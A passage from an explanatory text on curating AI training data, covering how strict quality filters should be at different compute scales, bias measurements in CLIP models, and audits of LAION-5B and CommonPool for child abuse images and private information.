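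Pouget and colleagues tried a form of reweighting with images. A model trained on five parts English data to one part translated worldwide data named 46.4% of landmarks correctly, compared with 43.8% for English data alone. ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same (70.3% and 70.4%). They also pretrained a model on worldwide data, then fine-tuned it on English pairs, which reached up to 45.9% on landmarks with no real loss on ImageNet. For a developer who already has a worldwide model, the second method takes much less computation than training a new one.

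Reweighting works less well when a filter has removed nearly everything. Restoring African American Language in FineWeb-Edu to its share in FineWeb would take a weight of about 30, which would also repeat any lyrics, advertisements and misclassified pages 30 times as often. For that dialect, a builder would do better to loosen the filter and have native speakers check the restored text, or to collect conversations from people who agree to share them.

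## Choosing how strict the filter should be

A builder who uses a quality filter has to decide how high a document or image-text pair must score to be kept. A strict cutoff leaves better examples but fewer of them, so a long training run has to repeat them, and the model learns less from each repeat. A loose cutoff keeps some of the dialect, local and conversational text that filters tend to remove, but also a lot of junk. The best cutoff therefore depends partly on how much computing power the builder has.

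### Repeating the best tenth

If a filter keeps a share *f* of a pool of *P* examples, a model trained on *N* examples, counting repeats, sees each surviving example *N*/(*fP*) times. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) gave the first account of how this repetition affects image-text models. They trained a small CLIP network on a pool of 128 million web pairs, and separately on the tenth of the pool that passed a filter like LAION's.

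After 128 million training examples, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the one trained on the unfiltered pool, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the other model. Intermediate cutoffs fitted the same pattern. With 32 million training examples, keeping the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With 640 million, keeping 40% worked best and keeping 10% to 20% worked worst.

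Goyal, Maini and colleagues assume that error falls as a power of the number of examples seen, and that the exponent shrinks each time the model sees the same example again:

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here *b* is the exponent for a new example, *k* is the number of times the model has already seen it, and τ is the number of repeats that halves the exponent.

A simpler invented case shows why the order reverses. Suppose a tenth of the 128 million pairs are good. The first viewing of a good pair is worth 1, the first viewing of any other pair is worth 0.2, and each repeat is worth 90% as much as the viewing before it.

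| Training examples | Total value, best tenth only | Total value, whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 83 million | 36 million |
| 640 million | 127 million | 147 million |

However long training lasts, a good pair is worth at most 10 in total, so the best tenth of the pool is worth at most 128 million. The limit for the whole pool is much higher.

The figure of 35 repeats is not a general limit. CLIP compares every image in a batch with every caption, so a larger pool offers many more new combinations. Goyal, Maini and colleagues suspect that filtered data would keep its lead for longer in a pool ten times the size. Repeats seem to lose value sooner for language models, where earlier work found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same text.

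### When no filter won

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether text needs filtering at all. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
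| Not too repetitive | 45.3% |
| Mostly English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules, including the three above | 13% |
| Full DCLM recipe, adding duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The smallest model did better with filtering, and there was no sign that this would change. But for models with 330 million weights or more, the unfiltered sample overtook all five filtered ones after enough training. It went from the worst of the six datasets to the best as computing power increased.

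The test measured average loss on three collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic educational texts. All three are in English, and the first two had been strictly filtered, so the test should have favoured filtered data. More than 70% of the unfiltered tokens had failed the English filter, yet the larger models gained from training on them.

The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it kept just 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, or 14 million, which is about a hundred novels. When Mohri and colleagues tested it with 100 million tokens instead, the unfiltered sample still performed better.

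They then deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and real web pages with the words of each page shuffled. Small models got worse, but a model with 330 million weights ended up slightly better with the shuffled pages, even when there were several times as many of them as normal pages. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn something from it. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle bad data in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest.

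### A crossover near 10<sup>30</sup> operations

On the larger samples, Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text only with the RefinedWeb version. For a model with a billion weights, unfiltered text became better after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, about three passes at 2 billion tokens and about ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a model with 80 million weights, unfiltered text never became better on the largest sample.

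To project this to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they used the standard estimate of training compute,

$$C = 6MN$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *M* the number of weights and *N* the number of training tokens, counting repeats. They extrapolated once on the assumption of 600 training tokens per weight and once on the assumption of four passes through the pool. Both gave a crossover near 10<sup>30</sup> operations, although by the formula they describe very different training runs. The first would have about 17 trillion weights and make 42 passes through the pool, and the second would have about 170 trillion weights.

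Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so reaching the crossover would take about 2,000 times as much compute. Their estimate is based on a 2025 document about xAI's Grok 4, and the largest runs of late 2026 may well be bigger. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the compute needed.

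The projection is shaky because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments, and each extrapolation uses at most five points, one for each model size. A line can fit so few points closely and still be wrong that far out. Mohri and colleagues also expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is scarce, which for now is true everywhere. Their result supports loosening filters as models grow more strongly than it supports dropping them.

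### The best share to keep

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, tried to say how fast the filter should loosen. Their filter ranks web pages by how closely they resemble questions from standard benchmarks. They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of two collections, then fitted a formula for the best percentage to keep. For Nemotron-CC, a web collection that includes machine-rewritten text, it was

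$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\, C^{0.25}$$

and for DCLM-RefinedWeb, the RefinedWeb-style version of DCLM-Pool, it was

$$F = 6\times10^{-3}\, C^{0.14}$$

Ten times the computing power therefore means keeping about 1.8 times as much of the first collection and 1.4 times as much of the second.

| Training operations | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 4% | 4% |
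| 10<sup>21</sup> | 7% | 5% |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 13% | 7% |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 22% | 10% |

These are shares of collections that others had already filtered. RefinedWeb's rules keep about 13% of the raw text, so a tenth of DCLM-RefinedWeb is little more than 1% of the raw text.

No model in this comparison saw the same text twice, so repetition can't explain the trend. Larger models apparently get more out of messy text. When Mizrahi and colleagues fixed the model at 6.6 billion weights and trained it for longer, the best share rose more slowly, by about a third for each tenfold increase in tokens.

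The formulas can't safely be extrapolated to larger training runs. The first reaches 100% at about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the largest developers have already passed, and the second at about 10<sup>30</sup>. Even the figures for 10<sup>23</sup> are extrapolations, because the models behind the formulas were trained with at most 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* looked for the same trend with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear sign of it after accounting for random variation. It suggests that Mizrahi and colleagues got a different result because they extrapolated. But its models had only 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, and its largest runs used about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Over that range, the two formulas predict that the best share rises from 2% or 3% to between 5% and 7%, a change that noisy benchmarks could easily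 hide. The null result is a good reason to distrust the exact exponents, but it is weak evidence against a gradual loosening of the filter.

In the same paper, stricter filtering usually raised benchmark accuracy but often made models worse at predicting the high-quality reference text that the filtered data was supposed to resemble. A builder who measures loss may therefore choose a looser filter than one who measures benchmark scores. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, though they saw roughly the same trends, with much more noise, on three benchmarks.

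### What these studies leave out

None of these experiments measures fairness. Mizrahi and colleagues ran BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, but they averaged its score into a commonsense reasoning category.

Their results do show that a strict filter can have a narrow benefit. Selecting pages that resembled ten standard benchmarks raised the average score on those ten from 63.3 to 66.5. On 39 other benchmarks, the average was 44.2 with or without this filter, and 46.3 with a general quality filter. A filter tuned to benchmarks is therefore unlikely to do much for a community whose questions appear in no benchmark.

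The loss figures in the unfiltered-text experiments are no more informative about small groups. Deas and colleagues found that African American Language is very rare in C4 and FineWeb-Edu. A model could therefore become much better or worse at the dialect without a visible change in its average loss on those collections.

Looser filtering probably improves coverage, because more of each group's text survives. But prejudiced text could still harm a large model that learns well despite shuffled words, because stereotypes are consistent patterns. Mohri and colleagues expect consistent errors to do harm, and they say that a model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it.

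They also work out a simplified model of when filtering helps. Suppose a share *q* of the relevant text gives the right answer to a question, and the filter keeps a share *r* of the right text and a share *w* of the wrong text. The model's probability of answering correctly after filtering is then

$$\frac{qr}{qr + (1-q)w}$$

which is higher than *q* only if the filter keeps right text more often than wrong text. Take a question about safer sex that 80% of web pages answer correctly. If a filter keeps 10% of the correct pages and 5% of the wrong ones, the probability rises to 89%. If a word list reverses those rates, because accurate pages use plainer words, the probability falls to 67%. A filter can thus improve the average answer and still make a model worse on the subjects where it discards the wrong pages.

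### Bias in 131 models

For image-text models, there are two large studies of bias and training data, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Ghate and colleagues tested 131 CLIP-style models for associations with pleasant and unpleasant things. For each picture or text *w*, they calculated *s*(*w*), its average similarity to pleasant items minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The bias between two groups *X* and *Y* is

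$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s}$$

A positive *d* means that the model is biased in the same direction as people tend to be, for example by placing European Americans closer than African Americans to pleasant things.

Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of training dataset predicted *d* better than anything else they examined, while dataset size and model size had no significant effect. Their baseline was CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs whose builders had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on DFN data, which a neural network had selected for quality, had a *d* 0.61 higher than the baseline. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed for performance tend to increase bias.

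The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. DFN stands out, but DataComp, a filtered subset of CommonPool, scored 0.36 above the baseline, and CommonPool scored 0.40. The scores also combine tests on people with tests on flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons. A model that has learned people's preference for flowers over insects counts as more biased, although nobody would want to correct that preference.

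The link between bias and better performance comes mostly from those harmless tests. For instruments and weapons, the correlation between bias and performance on 35 tasks was between 0.71 and 0.82. Among the tests on people, it was positive and significant only for race, and only when the test used pictures alone (0.35). For gender it was negative in two set-ups. Ghate and colleagues counted a preference for women as the usual human direction, so in those set-ups the better models leaned more towards men.

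### Worst-group accuracy in 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) reach the more favourable verdict on filtering in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They measured worst-group accuracy in 194 models on two tests. In CelebA, the model must identify whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and the worst group is usually blond men, because the blond people in the pictures tend to be women. In UrbanCars, the model must classify a car as a city or country type. The pictures are composites that may place a pickup truck in a city street beside a traffic light, so a model that relies on the surroundings misclassifies it.

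Larger training datasets correlated with higher worst-group accuracy on both tests. Model size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. They call the 25-point gap "attributable to curation alone".

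#### Does the 25-point gap survive?

A closer look does not support that conclusion. On CelebA, the test that uses images of people, the same two datasets score 78.0% and 77.7%. DFNDR-2B was also "reinforced" as well as filtered, meaning that its builders added extra captions and the outputs of stronger models as training signals. DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, averages 62.8% on UrbanCars, which narrows the gap to about nine points.

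The averages also cover different kinds of network. Sarridis and colleagues compared groups of models that differ only in their training data and report that filtered and larger datasets tended to do better, but give no figure for this gap within those groups. Their separate results on image detail allow a partial check because they include CLIP models of the same design (B/16 and B/32) trained on six datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

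| Training data | UrbanCars, B/16 | UrbanCars, B/32 | CelebA, B/16 | CelebA, B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% | 72.2% | 75.8% |

On UrbanCars, CommonCrawl-2.5B comes second in both columns, and no filtered dataset beats it by more than 1.2 points. Its overall average is low because of larger networks, one of which scored 26.8%. On CelebA, it does worse than both LAION datasets, so filtering may have helped with faces. Neither DFN dataset appears in this comparison.

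CommonCrawl-2.5B may itself be filtered. The B/16 network trained on it is as accurate on ImageNet as the one trained on LAION-2B, which would be surprising for a raw crawl. The CommonCrawl-2.5B models appear to be MetaCLIP's, whose builders selected and balanced the image-text pairs.

UrbanCars scores also vary widely among models trained on the same data. Three models of different sizes from one family, all trained on Google's WebLI data, scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%. Given that 48-point range, a 25-point difference between two averages is weak evidence about the effect of training data.

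#### How both can hold

Both studies could be right, because Sarridis and colleagues measured accuracy and Ghate and colleagues measured association bias. A filter that keeps captions closely matched to their pictures should help a model recognise blond hair on anyone, but it could also strengthen the model's associations between groups of people and pleasant or unpleasant things.

Models trained on DFN-5B, the larger version of DFN, had the highest average worst-group accuracy on CelebA (86.2%), but DFN models as a family had the strongest associations in Ghate and colleagues' tests. These results don't establish a general rule about filtering and associations, because a CLIP filter made the model's choices between "Male" and "Female" more even in the WebLI filtering experiment. A builder therefore has to test each candidate dataset for both worst-group accuracy and associations.

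### Trying several cutoffs before the full run

Suppose a team has a pool of 10 trillion tokens and enough compute to train a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion of them, which takes about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The number of repeats then depends on how much of the pool the team keeps. If it keeps 3%, the model will see each document about seven times. If it keeps 10%, the model will see each one twice, and if it keeps 30% or more, no document needs to be repeated.

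The team then tests the cutoffs at small scale. It takes a random 1% of the pool, filters it to keep 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%, and trains on 20 billion tokens each time, so that documents repeat as often as they would in the full run. It should use two model sizes, say 400 million and 1 billion weights, because the best cutoff changes as models grow. Running each combination twice shows how much the results vary by chance. The 16 runs take less than 2% of the budget.

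For each run, the team records average performance and the results for every group that matters, including associations. Small models often score close to chance on difficult benchmarks, so loss on held-out text is a useful addition. This text should come from the groups themselves, such as conversations that native speakers agreed to share. It must not have passed through the filter under test, because the filter would remove the same kinds of text from the evaluation as from the training data.

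The results for the larger model might look like this invented example.

| Share kept | Average score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48.1% | 35% |
| 10% | 49.0% | 39% |
| 30% | 48.8% | 43% |
| 100% | 45.9% | 42% |

If repeated runs differ by about 0.3 points on average, the team can't tell 10% and 30% apart by the average score, and should choose 30% for its four-point gain in the worst-off group. To support this choice, the group's test needs about 1,000 examples, which gives a three-point margin of error at an accuracy near 40%. If a looser filter works best for the larger pilot model than for the smaller one, that is another reason to lean towards 30%, because the final model will be seven times larger again.

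A team with many possible filters can screen them first with small models. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, trained two small models for each of many single criteria, combined the best five criteria into 12 candidate filters, and tested only the most promising at several scales. The ranking from the small runs held in those tests. One of their criteria kept only text that a classifier judged culturally universal. It improved results in mathematics and programming but slightly lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, which they attribute to the loss of law, social science and regional history. A team that tested only programming would have adopted that filter without noticing the loss.

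The chosen cutoff applies only to the quality filter. Private details and images of child abuse must be removed whatever the budget, though some researchers keep toxic text on purpose so they can correct the model later. Different parts of the pool can also have different cutoffs. If the pilot runs show that keeping 10% hurts performance on one dialect but works well for everything else, the team can keep 10% of the general text and half of the pages in that dialect, then retrain the small models to check that the change helped.

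## Checking a dataset too large for people to read

A team still has to find out what got through the filter, whichever cutoff it chooses. One person checking one image-text pair per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 810 years to look through the 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B. Auditors can check a random sample or use software to search the whole dataset for particular problems. How well either method works depends mostly on how rare the problem is.

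### What a random sample can miss

Suppose a share *p* of a dataset is bad in some way. The probability that *n* randomly chosen items include no bad ones is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an auditor finds no bad pairs in a large sample of *n* pairs, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/*n* of the dataset is bad. For a sample of 10,000 pairs, that limit is 0.03%, which in LAION-5B would be about 1.8 million pairs.

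A random sample is good enough for finding common problems. Birhane and colleagues' software flagged about 0.3% of LAION captions as hateful, so a random sample of 10,000 captions would include about 30 of them. Rare problems require much larger samples. If 3,000 of the 5.85 billion images are illegal, an auditor needs a random sample of about 6 million to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Estimating the number of illegal images to within 10% would take about 384 finds, which would require a sample of roughly 750 million. Removing them all would require checking every image.

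Looking through a dataset's images can also be illegal, because it is a federal crime in the United States to view, search for or possess images of child sexual abuse, even by accident, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION's developers knew that their filters might miss such images. In 2021, their lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in the project's public chat that the team had tried to remove them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, a website that hosted the dataset. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway.

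Then the AI researcher Alex Champandard found another caption that seemed to describe abuse. He told David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who started investigating in September 2023. Thiel described the investigation in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The entries in the original tip matched no known abuse images, so Thiel needed a better way to choose what to check.

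For every image, LAION had published an "unsafe" score, a classifier's estimate of how likely the image was to be sexually explicit. Thiel sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares each image's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. A perceptual hash is a numerical fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. At the service's default rate of five links per second, checking 300,000 links takes less than a day, whereas checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years.

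The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such images, checked the matches. Thiel then used the confirmed images to find others. The dataset included the numbers that CLIP had calculated for each image, so he could look up the images whose numbers were closest to those of a confirmed one. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA, including some that the unsafe score had not ranked near the top. To find abuse images that were not in any database, he used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and sent its top results to the Canadian centre. The researchers viewed no abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

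Thiel (2023) published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December 2023. He had found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them.

The unsafe scores made this feasible. Suppose all 3,000 illegal images were among the 3% of pairs with the highest scores, about 176 million pairs. A random sample from that 3% would need about 176,000 images to have a 95% chance of including one, compared with 6 million from the whole dataset. Each confirmed image could then help locate similar ones.

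But a targeted search can't show how many images it missed. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were dead, though the images may have been online when developers trained on them. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. He scanned only LAION-5B, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that other public datasets may contain the same material. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and said he could study this one only because LAION had been open about its data.

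#### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

Cleaning the dataset was difficult because it was public. If LAION deleted a few thousand links, anyone who compared the old and new versions would have a list of illegal images. Thiel had begun the project hoping to clean the dataset, but he came to think that websites should stop offering it for download.

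On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.53 billion pairs. In early 2023, LAION had calculated an exact fingerprint of every image to prevent anyone from secretly replacing the pictures behind the links. For the new version, it compared these with 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, and with more from Thiel, so nobody had to open a link. It removed the 2,236 entries that matched. It also removed tens of millions of others with high unsafe scores and suspicious captions, so comparing the two versions does not reveal which links are illegal.

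LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit and says it refutes higher estimates. But the limit applies only to unaltered images that experts already knew about, since changing one pixel changes an exact fingerprint. Thiel was also looking for images that no database contained. LAION reports only 1,714 matches for the 3,114 fingerprints he supplied, so exact matching may have missed some of what he found.

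The two sides agree on the main practical point, the value of fingerprint lists from child-protection organisations. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended that everyone building web datasets obtain these lists. Thiel said they would have let LAION remove every known image while assembling the dataset. Removing the images afterwards is much less effective, because releasing a cleaned version doesn't delete the old copies or change the models already trained on them. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

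### Passports and résumés in CommonPool

Fingerprints work for abuse images because experts have already compiled the lists, but no such list exists for private information. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched the public CommonPool collection for private information.

Researchers downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, 0.1% of the collection's 12.8 billion. They used software to read any text inside the images and other software to search for names, number patterns and keywords, then inspected the flagged images by eye. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, American social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

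For résumés and job application letters, they went through the results systematically.

| Stage | Images |
|---|---|
| Text in the image includes a word such as "resume" | 3,770 |
| Image still available to download | 3,634 |
| Legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| Belongs to someone with a matching online profile | 168 |

A match required at least three shared details, such as a job title, city and graduation year. Because the sample was random, Hong and colleagues could estimate that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. The true number is probably higher, because a caption search found about 14,000 more possible résumés, too many for the team to check, and some real people have no public profile to match.

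There were 168 of these résumés in 12.8 million pairs, so a random sample of 10,000 pairs would have an 88% chance of containing none. The audit found them because it combined a very large random sample with software that left people only a few thousand images to examine.

Some of the résumés gave a home address, disability, religion or criminal record. Others included referees' phone numbers or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Posting a résumé online for employers to read is not consent to its use in training data, and the referees and children may not have agreed to anything. At least 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image site, so deleting the original would not have removed every copy.

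#### A hundred million faces

CommonPool's builders tried to protect people by blurring the faces that a detector found. In their own test, the detector found 90.5% of faces, but 24% of the areas it marked were not faces. A commercial detector found 93.8% of faces, with an error rate of 14%. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring missed faces in at least 100 million images. The detector missed 20 of 139 pictures that showed faces and had captions giving someone's full name together with their race, religion or sexual orientation.

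Missing one face in ten exposes a very large number of people in a collection of billions of images, though the same error rate may be acceptable in a camera app. Users can also turn the blurring off when they download the images, and the published coordinates of each face make faces easier to extract.

### Labelling 200 million people

Supporters of web-scale data can reply that people don't need to read a corpus if software can label every item in it. The best example is *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, in which Leander Girrbach and colleagues labelled almost everyone visible in the dataset.

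They first ran an object detector over the 376 million images they could still download, and it drew 276.8 million boxes around people. They then discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because software could not reliably judge gender in them. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label these, they used three AI models to classify the apparent gender of people in a sample of 3 million boxes, and apparent race or ethnicity in a sample of 7 million images. They kept mainly examples that all three models labeled the same way, used them to train two faster classifiers, and ran those on every box. The race classifier labeled each box with one of seven groups or "unclear".

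Two people then labelled 648 of the images. For race and ethnicity, they agreed with the classifier (average kappa 0.638) almost as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.654). Neither figure is high, and a better classifier could not raise the first much, because the annotators often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

#### What the labels revealed

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. Girrbach's team thinks this imbalance explains why CLIP treats men as the default. It may contribute, but men make up only about 55% of the people with a clear gender label. The WebLI models described earlier chose "Male" for about 85% of random pictures. If LAION's models behave similarly, the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

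The team also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Compared with their share of the whole dataset, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared beside these words about three times as often, people who looked Black 51% more often, and people who looked White 22% less often. The people in these pictures didn't necessarily commit crimes, and some may be victims, judges or actors.

These labels also made it possible to compare bias in the data with bias in models. For each of 2,261 words for people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the team calculated the share of women in the matching images and measured how strongly CLIP associated the word with women. The two had a correlation ρ of 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which photographs they used to test CLIP. The share of the variation in model bias that a straight line can predict is

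$$R^2 = \rho^2$$

or about 57% to 71%. For two versions of Stable Diffusion it was 63% and 64%. The paper summarises this as 60–70% of gender bias.

This is the clearest evidence so far that image-text models learn much of their gender bias from simple patterns in the captions. But nobody retrained a model on balanced data, so the result does not show that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias. It also doesn't extend to race, because too few captions paired the relevant words with people who were not White.

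The labelling software may slightly inflate the correlation. It includes a network closely related to CLIP, and it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. If CLIP does the same, their outputs will match because both rely on clothing. The effect is probably small, since the human check found no men labelled as women or the reverse.

### Should a classifier assign race?

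These labels record how software trained on other people's judgements classifies a person's appearance. They can be wrong about who someone is, which is why FHIBE's builders asked people to describe themselves. The gender classifier also has no non-binary option, and the race classifier has no category for many mixed or indigenous identities.

The labels could cause harm even if they were accurate. A list of 200 million people sorted by apparent race would be useful for surveillance. The people in LAION-400M never disclosed their race to the dataset's builders, and software has now inferred it without their consent. Hong and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law generally forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless a condition such as explicit consent applies.

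Without labels, however, the team could not have measured the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words. Refusing to label race leaves such patterns in the data, where a model will still learn them.

Girrbach's team releases the race and gender labels only on request, to people who accept terms of use. But it publishes the machine-written descriptions of each person, which often state that someone is a woman or wears traditional Middle Eastern dress. Anyone could use these descriptions to rebuild many of the restricted labels.

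An audit could do most of this with far fewer labels. Labelling about 400 images for each of the 2,261 words would give the share of women for each word to within five percentage points. This would require at most about 900,000 images, and the auditor could delete the individual labels after calculating the totals. Labelling everyone is necessary only to measure very rare combinations or to rebalance the dataset itself.

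### One false alarm in a hundred

Software that labels everything also makes mistakes on everything. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items sounds accurate, but on 400 million items it produces about 4 million false alarms. If a share *p* of items is bad and the detector catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *w* of the rest, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

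$$\frac{rp}{rp + w(1-p)}$$

The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of bad items.

| Bad items among 400 million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million (1 in 100) | 3.6 million | 4 million | 48% |
| 40,000 (1 in 10,000) | 36,000 | 4 million | 0.9% |
| 400 (1 in a million) | 360 | 4 million | 0.009% |

Deleting everything the detector flags would be unfair, because word lists and toxicity filters make more of their mistakes on some groups than on others. The 1% loss of data would hardly matter if the false alarms were spread evenly. Having people check the alarms would be fairer, but at ten seconds each, 4 million would take one person between five and six working years.

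A second detector can reduce the work. Suppose there are 40,000 bad items, and a second detector with the same error rates checks everything the first one flagged. If their errors are independent, about 32,000 bad items and 40,000 harmless ones remain flagged, which one person can check in about five weeks. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes, so more false alarms would remain. The second detector also misses a tenth of the bad items the first one caught.

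The builder should then check a random sample of the items that neither detector flagged, to estimate how many bad items both missed. Even if a sample of 10,000 contains none, up to about 120,000 could remain in the dataset. That many may be tolerable if they are something like insulting captions, but not if they are passports.

### Search tools

A public search tool lets outsiders look for problems that the dataset's builders didn't anticipate. Tools such as those in *What's In My Big Data?* can count how often a particular name, phrase or test question appears in a text corpus. LAION released CLIP retrieval, which finds images in LAION-5B that match a written description. Its developers argued that people could use it to find their own pictures and ask to have them removed.

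One person found their medical records that way. When they asked for the images to be taken down, a LAION developer replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because the dataset contained only links. Hong and colleagues object that such a system leaves the work to the people affected, most of whom don't know that the dataset exists. A stranger can also use the search to collect information about someone. The public search page has since closed, though anyone with enough technical skill can still run the code.

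A name search won't find a name that appears only inside a photograph. Search tools are most useful for checking a specific suspicion, as in Champandard's case.

Dead links also limit later audits. Girrbach's team could download 91% of LAION-400M in September 2022, about a year after its release. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their part of CommonPool two years after its creation, 21% of the links failed. An audit done several years later therefore covers a different dataset from the one used to train a model. Builders can avoid this problem by running the audit during construction and keeping the fingerprints, as LAION did.

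### Datasheets

A datasheet is a set of written answers to standard questions about a dataset: why someone built it, where the contents came from, what it should and shouldn't be used for, and who maintains it. It can include information that no search of the data would reveal, such as whether the subjects consented or what the builders threw away. Bender and colleagues thought a dataset should be no larger than its builders can document in this way.

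A datasheet can include only what the dataset's builders know. CommonPool's builders wrote in theirs that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Hong and colleagues' audit confirmed this, but the builders had not indicated how many passports or résumés the dataset contained. They intended the collection for academic research but released it under a licence that allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, about 2.2 million times.

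Many datasets lack even basic documentation. In 2024, MIT News reported on an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets on popular hosting sites. More than 70% were missing some licensing information, and about half had information that contained errors.

The European standards body ETSI has tried to make documentation more exact by defining formulas for 18 measures of data quality. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes a trial on an American census dataset. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals. The dataset also recorded 31% of men but only 11% of women as high earners, a gap that counts as a warning of bias under ETSI's method.

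That warning needs interpretation, since an accurate record of unequal incomes would trigger it too. The measures also suit tables better than web pages. A web corpus has no column for sex, as a census does, so the builder would first need a classifier like the ones for LAION-400M, with the same errors and ethical problems.

### Disclosure laws

Most developers of commercial models publish neither their data nor a datasheet, but lawmakers have begun to require at least a summary. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California to post documentation of its training data online. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, the types of data, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes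 copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law defines training to include fine-tuning and testing, so it covers small curated datasets as well as web-scale ones. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

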